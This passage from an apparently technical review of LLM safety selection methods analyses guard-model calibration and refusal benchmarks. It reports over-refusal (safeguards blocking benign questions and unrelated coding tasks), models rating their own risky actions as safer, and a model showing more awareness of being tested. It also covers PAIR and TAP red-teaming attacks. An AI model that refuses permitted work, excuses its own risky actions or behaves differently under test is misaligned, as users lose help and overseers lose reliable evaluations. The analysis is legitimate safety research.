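where the level $\ell$ makes the weights average one. The system then draws a reply with probability proportional to its weight. The setting $\beta$ controls how far the choice may move from a purely random one. Suppose three survivors have rewards of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. With $\beta=1$, the system sends them 23, 33 and 43 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it always sends the third.

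This limits amplification at every $N$. If a share $\eta$ of the replies that pass the filter are unsafe, and $W$ is the width of the clipped reward range, the chance of sending an unsafe reply is at most

$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{W}{\beta}\,\eta(1-\eta)}.$$

The limit is 11 per cent when $\eta$ is 1 per cent and $\beta$ equals $W$, however many replies the system draws. The method cannot remove the original contamination because it cannot identify which survivors are unsafe.

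With Skywork, regularised selection sent unsafe replies 8.7 per cent of the time at $N=256$, compared with 6.8 per cent for taking the top score. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe replies, so taking the top score made unsafe replies less frequent. Regularisation limited this improvement, keeping the rate close to the 9.1 per cent at $N=1$. It would have limited a harmful change in the same way, so the method protects against a bad reward model but reduces the benefit of a good one. A developer can find out which case applies by having people label the highest-scoring survivors on a sample of prompts.

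### Do penalties and linear programs share the problem?

The theorem covers a threshold rule, which applies a filter and then takes the maximum. Wachi and colleagues do not extend it to penalties or linear programs, so what follows about those methods is inference.

The same inequality holds for best-of-N with a fixed penalty, because the proof requires only that the system draws independent replies and sends the eligible one with the highest score. In this case every reply is eligible, the score is $r-\lambda c$, and $t$ is a cut-off on that penalised score. The penalty helps when the cost model assigns a high cost to an unsafe reply, since this lowers the reply's score. But an unsafe reply with an underestimated cost can still have the highest score, and drawing more samples makes such a reply more likely to appear. Calibrating the multiplier doesn't prevent this, because calibration controls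 the learned cost and not the real harm.

A linear program also favours replies whose helpfulness is overestimated or whose risk is underestimated. With a threshold, underestimating a reply's risk matters only if it moves the reply below the cut-off, but in a linear program any underestimate frees some of the risk budget. Mixing replies doesn't protect against these errors either, because the program puts all the weight on at most two replies. Regularised selection limits this concentration.

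In the four-reply example, the rules can respond differently to the same scoring error. Suppose the guard model scores the unrestricted answer's extra risk at 0.04 when it is really 0.60. A threshold at 0.10, a penalty of 3 and the linear program all send that answer every time. If the score is 0.12 instead, the threshold sends the cautious answer, while the penalty still sends the unrestricted one. The linear program sends the unrestricted answer five times in six and refuses otherwise, so its true average extra risk is 0.50.

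The threshold does worse when the guard model overestimates risk. If the guard model scores the cautious answer at 0.11 instead of 0.05, the threshold rejects every answer and refuses. The linear program sends the full answer with safeguards two-thirds of the time, which keeps the true risk at 0.10.

None of this covers methods that steer a reply as the model writes it, because their candidates are not independent samples. Wachi and colleagues suspect that repeatedly steering towards high scores could amplify errors more, but they have no results on this.

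### Random noise and errors that selection seeks out

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested their linear program by adding random noise to Llama Guard's scores on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests, repeating each setting five times. The second column assumes that they added the noise to the logarithms, as the size of the noise suggests.

| Standard deviation of noise | Typical change in unsafe probability | Fulfilment rate | Safe count |
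|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.155 | 419 |
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 0.127 | 419 |
| 2 | 7-fold | 0.158 | 381 |
| 5 | 150-fold | 0.233 | 336 |

The paper concludes that performance degrades gradually, which is fair for the fulfilment rate but less so for safety, since the number of requests without a safe selection rose from 21 to 59 when the noise had a standard deviation of 2. The drop in the fulfilment rate at a standard deviation of 0.5 is also strange, since noise should not improve good scores. Perhaps the program had been exploiting errors in the original scores and the noise disrupted this, but the paper does not explain the drop.

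Random noise is a mild test because it is as likely to favour a safe reply as an unsafe one. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, one sample in 100 was unsafe but passed the filter, and its true reward was 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a safe reply. When the reward model's errors were equally large for both kinds of reply, the rate of unsafe selections fell to zero by $N=32$. When the errors were five times larger for unsafe replies, the rate rose from 2 per cent at $N=1$ to 99.96 per cent at $N=8{,}192$.

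SORRY-Bench seems to have the more dangerous pattern. About 30 per cent of its candidate replies are harmful, so choosing at random would give a fulfilment rate of 0.30. With a budget of 5, which hardly restricts risk, the linear program's rate was 0.725. The helpfulness score evidently favours harmful replies to these requests. A guard model that missed the harmful replies with the highest helpfulness scores would do far more damage than random noise. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh could test this by lowering the risk scores of only those replies and running the program again.

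Their robustness theorem covers errors of this kind only if no candidate reply's error exceeds a known limit. That limit has to grow with the number of replies, because the largest error tends to grow too. For normally distributed errors, the largest overestimate is typically about 1.8 standard deviations among 16 replies and 2.8 among 256.

### How well guard models are calibrated

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting a guard model's verdicts into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If verdicts with 95 per cent confidence are right 75 per cent of the time, the gap for that group is 20 points. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models and found them generally overconfident. Llama Guard 3's average calibration error on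 replies was 24 per cent, ranging from 17 per cent on replies written by Qwen to 37 per cent on those written by Koala.

Llama Guard 3 did better in a newer comparison, but its calibration still varied between datasets. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured an average calibration error of 9.5 per cent over seven datasets, the second lowest of 13 guard models. On BeaverTails the error was 26.6 per cent, close to the 32.3 per cent that Liu and colleagues found. Some of this variation may reflect different definitions of harm, but a developer still can't assume that a calibration result from one dataset will hold on another.

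A model can also rank text well but be poorly calibrated. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the largest Qwen3Guard model ranked unsafe text best on average, but its calibration error was 13.8 per cent. Poor calibration matters less for a threshold, which needs only a correct ranking and a cut-off chosen from data. A penalty or a linear program also uses the distances between scores, so distorted probabilities change the resulting decisions even when the ranking is right.

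Some safety scores leave little room for tuning the cut-off. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models for text and images, one that gives only a label and one that reasons first. The label-only model had a calibration error of 4.3 per cent, which a simple rescaling cut to 1.5 per cent. The reasoning model put 99.8 per cent of its scores at zero or one, so moving the cut-off had almost no effect.

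Lek and colleagues also found an error that could cause over-refusal. When they paired the same safe replies with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, Llama Guard 3 classified the replies as unsafe 21 percentage points more often, and Qwen3Guard 42 points more often. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging replies, showed no change. A filter with this fault can discard a good partial answer because the prompt was unsafe. In Safety Game, the error could also raise the fallback's risk score, which would loosen the limit on every other reply.

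Even perfect calibration would not prevent amplification. Suppose the guard model gives each of 20 replies a risk of 0.05, and 5 per cent of such replies really are harmful. If harmful replies always look the most helpful, the system sends a harmful reply whenever the 20 include one, which happens 64 per cent of the time. The guard model's probabilities are right for replies drawn at random, but not for replies selected because they look the most helpful.

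### Models that score their own replies

On SORRY-Bench, the self-scores used in Safety Game's main experiments agreed with human labels 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for Llama Guard. Labelling every reply "safe" would agree 69.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as the self-scores. The scores may still rank replies usefully, but these agreement rates don't support the paper's claim that both scorers fall within the range of noise it tested.

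Nguyen and Tran-Thanh accept that calibration is the bottleneck. Safety Game's fulfilment rate was 0.415 with Llama-3.2-1B's own scores and 0.155 with Llama Guard's.

Recent results on self-checking vary widely, though most concern whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports calibration errors of 6 per cent for one small model and 34 per cent for another on the same science questions. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), three models could barely distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that self-checks ranked correct answers well but hardly changed when the question was repeated. That stability supports the earlier objection to estimating Safety Game's score errors by repeating its questions.

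The scores are wrong partly because models tend to agree. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes models affirming almost any answer put to them, which inflates the probability of "true". Safety Game subtracts the fallback's score, which would cancel this bias if the bias multiplied every reply's probability by the same factor, but not if it favoured particular replies.

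In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and computer actions. The models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one test, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The practical remedy is to ask the safety question in a new conversation.

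A model that lacks some knowledge will still lack it in a fresh conversation. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models compare their own answers with those of other models. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong on a mathematics problem and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time. Models made this error less often when they reasoned before choosing. If harm judgements work the same way, a model that writes a dangerous reply because it doesn't know the reply is dangerous is also likely to score it as safe.

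Judgements of harm show less sign of such favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) also found none in mental-health conversations, but its two judges disagreed often enough to be a serious problem. They agreed on only about 60 per cent of the replies from some models, and on fewer from others.

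Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples can make a self-monitoring model look more reliable than it is when judging its own actions. Testing a filter on randomly sampled replies can similarly mislead a developer. Developers can learn more by running the whole system with the number of candidates it will use in practice and having people label the replies it sends.

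## What the tests of refusal and helpfulness measure

A system that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made up only of unsafe requests, even though it is useless. Many of the safety results for the methods discussed so far come from such tests, so it matters what else the methods' developers measured.

### What a fair test contains

Refusing at random is a milder version of the same trick. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 40 per cent of unsafe requests and refuses 2 per cent of safe ones. If a filter then refuses half of all requests by tossing a coin, harmful help falls to 20 per cent and over-refusal rises to 51 per cent. In general, if the model's two rates are $u_0$ and $o_0$ and the filter refuses a random share $p$ of requests, the new rates are

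$$u=(1-p)\,u_0,\qquad o=o_0+p\,(1-o_0).$$

These points lie on a straight line from the original model to total refusal. A method has to do better than this line to show that it can tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and a test can measure this only if it includes safe requests.

AdvGame does much better than random refusal, even in the result where it over-refuses most. Training cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 58.6 to 6.4 per cent, and the model still answered 69.9 per cent of the disguised harmless requests. Refusing at random to get the same reduction in harmful replies would have left only 11 per cent of the harmless requests answered.

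To rank two methods, researchers need results from each at several settings. If method A gives harmful help on 2 per cent of unsafe requests and refuses 10 per cent of safe ones, while method B has rates of 4 and 5 per cent, A may just be B with a stricter cut-off. Researchers can check by plotting harmful help against over-refusal for each method across its settings. The better method refuses fewer safe requests at the same rate of harmful help.

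A frontier between two measures shows a trade-off only if improving one worsens the other. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh describe their 12 budgets on SORRY-Bench as a continuous frontier between safety and coverage, where coverage is the number of requests that get a safe reply. But every request in that test is unsafe, so both measures improve as the budget tightens and are best at the strictest budget.

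Safe requests that look dangerous are the hardest to classify, but they are a small part of normal use, so a test also needs ordinary requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and a system makes the wrong decision on 5 per cent of safe requests and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. In a million requests, it gives harmful help 50 times and refuses 49,950 safe requests. A test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts would make the two errors look equally common. Testing ordinary requests can also show whether replies have become vaguer or less accurate without turning into refusals.

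### Tests of unsafe requests

SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories of harm. Its human annotators labelled nonsensical replies as refusals, but they labelled a reply as harmful if it started with a refusal and then gave substantial harmful help.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh added quality ratings because the labels don't measure whether a refusal helps the person who gets it. A flat refusal gets 1, a vague explanation gets 2, and a reply that moves to a safe and informative topic gets 3. The researchers tell the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, that the model refused the request. This isn't true of the nonsense replies, so some of those may have received ratings meant for real refusals.

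BeaverTails is much larger, with more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs that annotators labelled for 14 kinds of harm. Annotators also ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of the questions come from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies. The labels apply only to the replies in the dataset, so testing a new model on these questions requires a new judge to assess its replies. One of the judges that Chittepu and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini, seemed to merge helpfulness and safety into one quality.

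The result also depends on the question the judge is asked. Paulus and colleagues took an existing set of safety tests and had the judge decide whether the model's reply was harmful, instead of whether the model had refused. A judge looking for refusals could count one of AdvGame's deflections as compliance and fail it, while a judge looking for harm would pass it but would also pass nonsense.

A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because the attacks weren't written with that model in mind. On HarmBench's ready-made attacks, Paulus and colleagues' Qwen model gave harmful replies 4.7 per cent of the time, and Self-RedTeam's Qwen model 16.8 per cent. Paulus and colleagues then tested both models with PAIR and TAP, two programs that revise readable prompts in response to the target model's replies. PAIR succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time against their own model and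 37.2 per cent against Self-RedTeam's. TAP succeeded 10.0 and 40.3 per cent of the time. The judge also changed between the two sets of tests, which may explain some of the increase. Paulus and colleagues' model did better in both, but the fixed list made the gap between the models look much smaller.

### Tests of over-refusal

XSTest is the most common test set in the work discussed here. It has 250 safe questions in ten groups, including figures of speech, historical events and words with two meanings. Paulus and colleagues give the example of asking how to kill a Linux process. Another 200 questions have similar wording but are unsafe, so a model can't do well on both parts by answering everything.

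The questions are short and handwritten, and they have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them. There are also too few for small differences to mean much. AdvGame reduced the share that Qwen answered from 82.4 to 81.2 per cent, a difference of three questions, and each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A model that answered all 250 might still refuse up to 1.2 per cent of similar questions, at 95 per cent confidence.

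OR-Bench (2024) is large because language models wrote its prompts. It has 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but are meant to be safe, about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 that are harmful. Other language models checked which prompts were safe, so some labelled safe may be dangerous, and a model would be right to refuse those. Several strong models had refused the hard prompts, so a refusal rate on them reflects the difficulty of the set more than how often a model refuses in everyday use.

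Two sets from 2025 fill some of the gaps:

- FalseReject, from researchers at Amazon, has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories with worked answers for training, and a separate test set that people annotated.
- MS-XSB tests conversations of several turns, in which earlier messages can make it clear that an alarming question is harmless.

Uppaal and colleagues' OpenSafeIntent, from 2026, also looks at partial answers, which a count of refusals misses.

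Paulus and colleagues trained on plain requests from WildJailbreak and used some of its disguised requests for validation, so XSTest is the more independent of their two over-refusal tests.

### Multiple choice and word matching

For SafetyBench's 11,435 multiple-choice questions, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh ask the model which answer "follows safety and ethical guidelines" and tell it to give one letter. This tests whether a model can recognise the safe option, not whether it would write dangerous instructions on request or refuse a harmless question.

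Refusing is also always wrong on this test, because Nguyen and Tran-Thanh count the system's fallback reply as incorrect. A system that always refuses would score zero on SafetyBench and have a perfect fulfilment rate on SORRY-Bench, and neither result would measure the balance between refusal and helpfulness. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also ask for the "best, safest, and most helpful answer" in their HHH prompt, so when a model picks the wrong option, we can't tell from the score which of these qualities it misjudged.

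Models write their own answers to TruthfulQA questions. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh score these answers with BLEU, which measures how closely their wording matches correct and incorrect reference answers, so it can mark a true answer as wrong. For example, the incorrect reference might be "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you will develop arthritis" and the correct one "Nothing in particular happens". The answer "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you will not develop arthritis" is true but shares far more words with the incorrect reference.

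TruthfulQA accepts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so whether a refusal counts as correct can depend on its wording. To generate candidate answers, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh told each model to choose secretly between correct and incorrect answers, and between safe and unsafe-sounding ones, and to write 5 to 15 words. The resulting candidates are varied, but they don't resemble the replies a model would normally give.

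### How developers test current models

The leading developers have largely moved on from these public sets. OpenAI explains in the system card for GPT-5.6 that its standard tests had become relatively saturated, so it built new ones to represent difficult conversations from real use. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The main measure, `not_unsafe`, checks that a reply doesn't break the relevant policy, so a model that always refused would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* also includes `not_overrefuse`, which measures whether the model answers harmless requests.

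A large rise in refusals is hard to interpret without that second measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the extra refusals were random, Astra would have to refuse 79 per cent of all the requests that Sol would have answered, including legitimate ones. Users would notice that at once, so most of the improvement must come from better recognition of attacks. But this test would not detect a rise of a few percentage points in refusals to security professionals.

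Over-refusal also depends on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high-risk. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI planned to reduce GPT-6.2 Astra's cybersecurity refusals only for a small approved group. A single over-refusal rate can't describe a model with several settings. The reasoning setting matters too, since OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest one, to match most use, and its capability tests at the highest. The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to its behaviour in use.

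Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much depends on whether a test covers the model alone or the whole system. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Outside testers encountered the classifiers as well. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes two sets of results:

- Artificial Analysis found that the system handed about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions.
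- Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100 per cent on biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Publishing both scores is good practice, because together they show how much the replacement answers help. Some of the early blocking was excessive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the system switched to the weaker model when asked "What is protein?", although it later answered the same question normally.

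Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, allows a more direct measurement because it has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interrupted unrelated tasks. The difference is a fairly clean estimate of how much the safeguards lower the score on that test. paddo adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. A test of the main model alone would have missed those attacks.

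Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. It also reports that, on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

Refusal rates for Anthropic's systems therefore range from the 0.05 per cent of live traffic that the classifiers tested on Sonnet 4.5 would have refused to nearly 100 per cent of biology questions for Fable 5. Both the safeguards and the requests differ. Comparisons with the small models in most of these studies also mean little unless the systems are tested on the same prompts. AdvGame's Llama model left 30 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests unanswered, which is 600 times the classifiers' rate on live traffic,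 but this doesn't show that the model is 600 times as cautious.

### Which results can be compared

The table covers the main tests of 12 methods. "No separate set" means the researchers measured helpfulness on the same kind of prompts as safety.

| Method | Where it acts | Models | Harmless prompts | Judges | Threshold as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Training | Alpaca-7B | No separate set | People, GPT-4 | No |
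| SACPO | Training | Alpaca-7B | 129 | GPT-4 | No |
| AdvGame | Training | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak, XSTest | GPT-4o | No |
| Self-RedTeam | Training | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak, XSTest | Guard model, other automated judges | No |
| MAGIC | Training | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak, XSTest | Qwen3Guard, GPT-4o | No |
| LARA | Selection | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B | No separate set | Reward and cost models, GPT-4o-mini | No |
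| Conformal Arbitrage | Selection | GPT-4.1 | No separate set | Existing human labels | No |
| Constrained pessimistic sampling | Selection | Qwen2.5-7B | None | HarmBench classifier, GPT-5-mini | Yes, with the same filter |
| Safety Game | Selection | Five models, 1B to 20B | 50 ordinary, 50 borderline | Human labels, language models | Yes, but tuned only on unsafe prompts |
| InferenceGuard | While writing | Alpaca-7B, Beaver-7B-v3 | No separate set | Reward and cost models | A similar rule, not tuned |
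| Value-filtered decoding | While writing | Three small open models | No separate set | Llama 8B | The method is a tuned threshold |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Screening | Claude | Live traffic | Count of refusals | The method is a tuned threshold |

Differences in judges or settings affect the over-refusal scores of AdvGame, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, as they did the harm scores, even though the three share two test sets and start from some of the same models. On XSTest, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored about 12 points lower in Paulus and colleagues' test than in the other two, a larger gap than any change the three methods produced.

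Comparing selection methods across studies is harder still, because the methods chose from different sets of replies. LARA chose among 20 replies from models with 3 billion parameters, Conformal Arbitrage chose between two existing replies, and Safety Game chose among 16 on SORRY-Bench. A rule that does well with one set may have few options in another. Chittepu and colleagues also checked LARA's calibration on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same pattern, but they did not test helpfulness and over-refusal more widely there.

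Only the studies of Safety Game and constrained pessimistic sampling directly compare a threshold with another selection rule on the same replies. Neither study tested the threshold at several settings on harmless prompts, so they cannot show how much over-refusal each rule causes at a given level of safety.

Researchers could easily add the missing comparison for the three methods that train against an attacker. They could put a guard model in front of Qwen2.5-7B without the adversarial training, run the guard at several cut-offs on the same WildJailbreak and XSTest prompts, and score the replies with the same judge used for the trained models.
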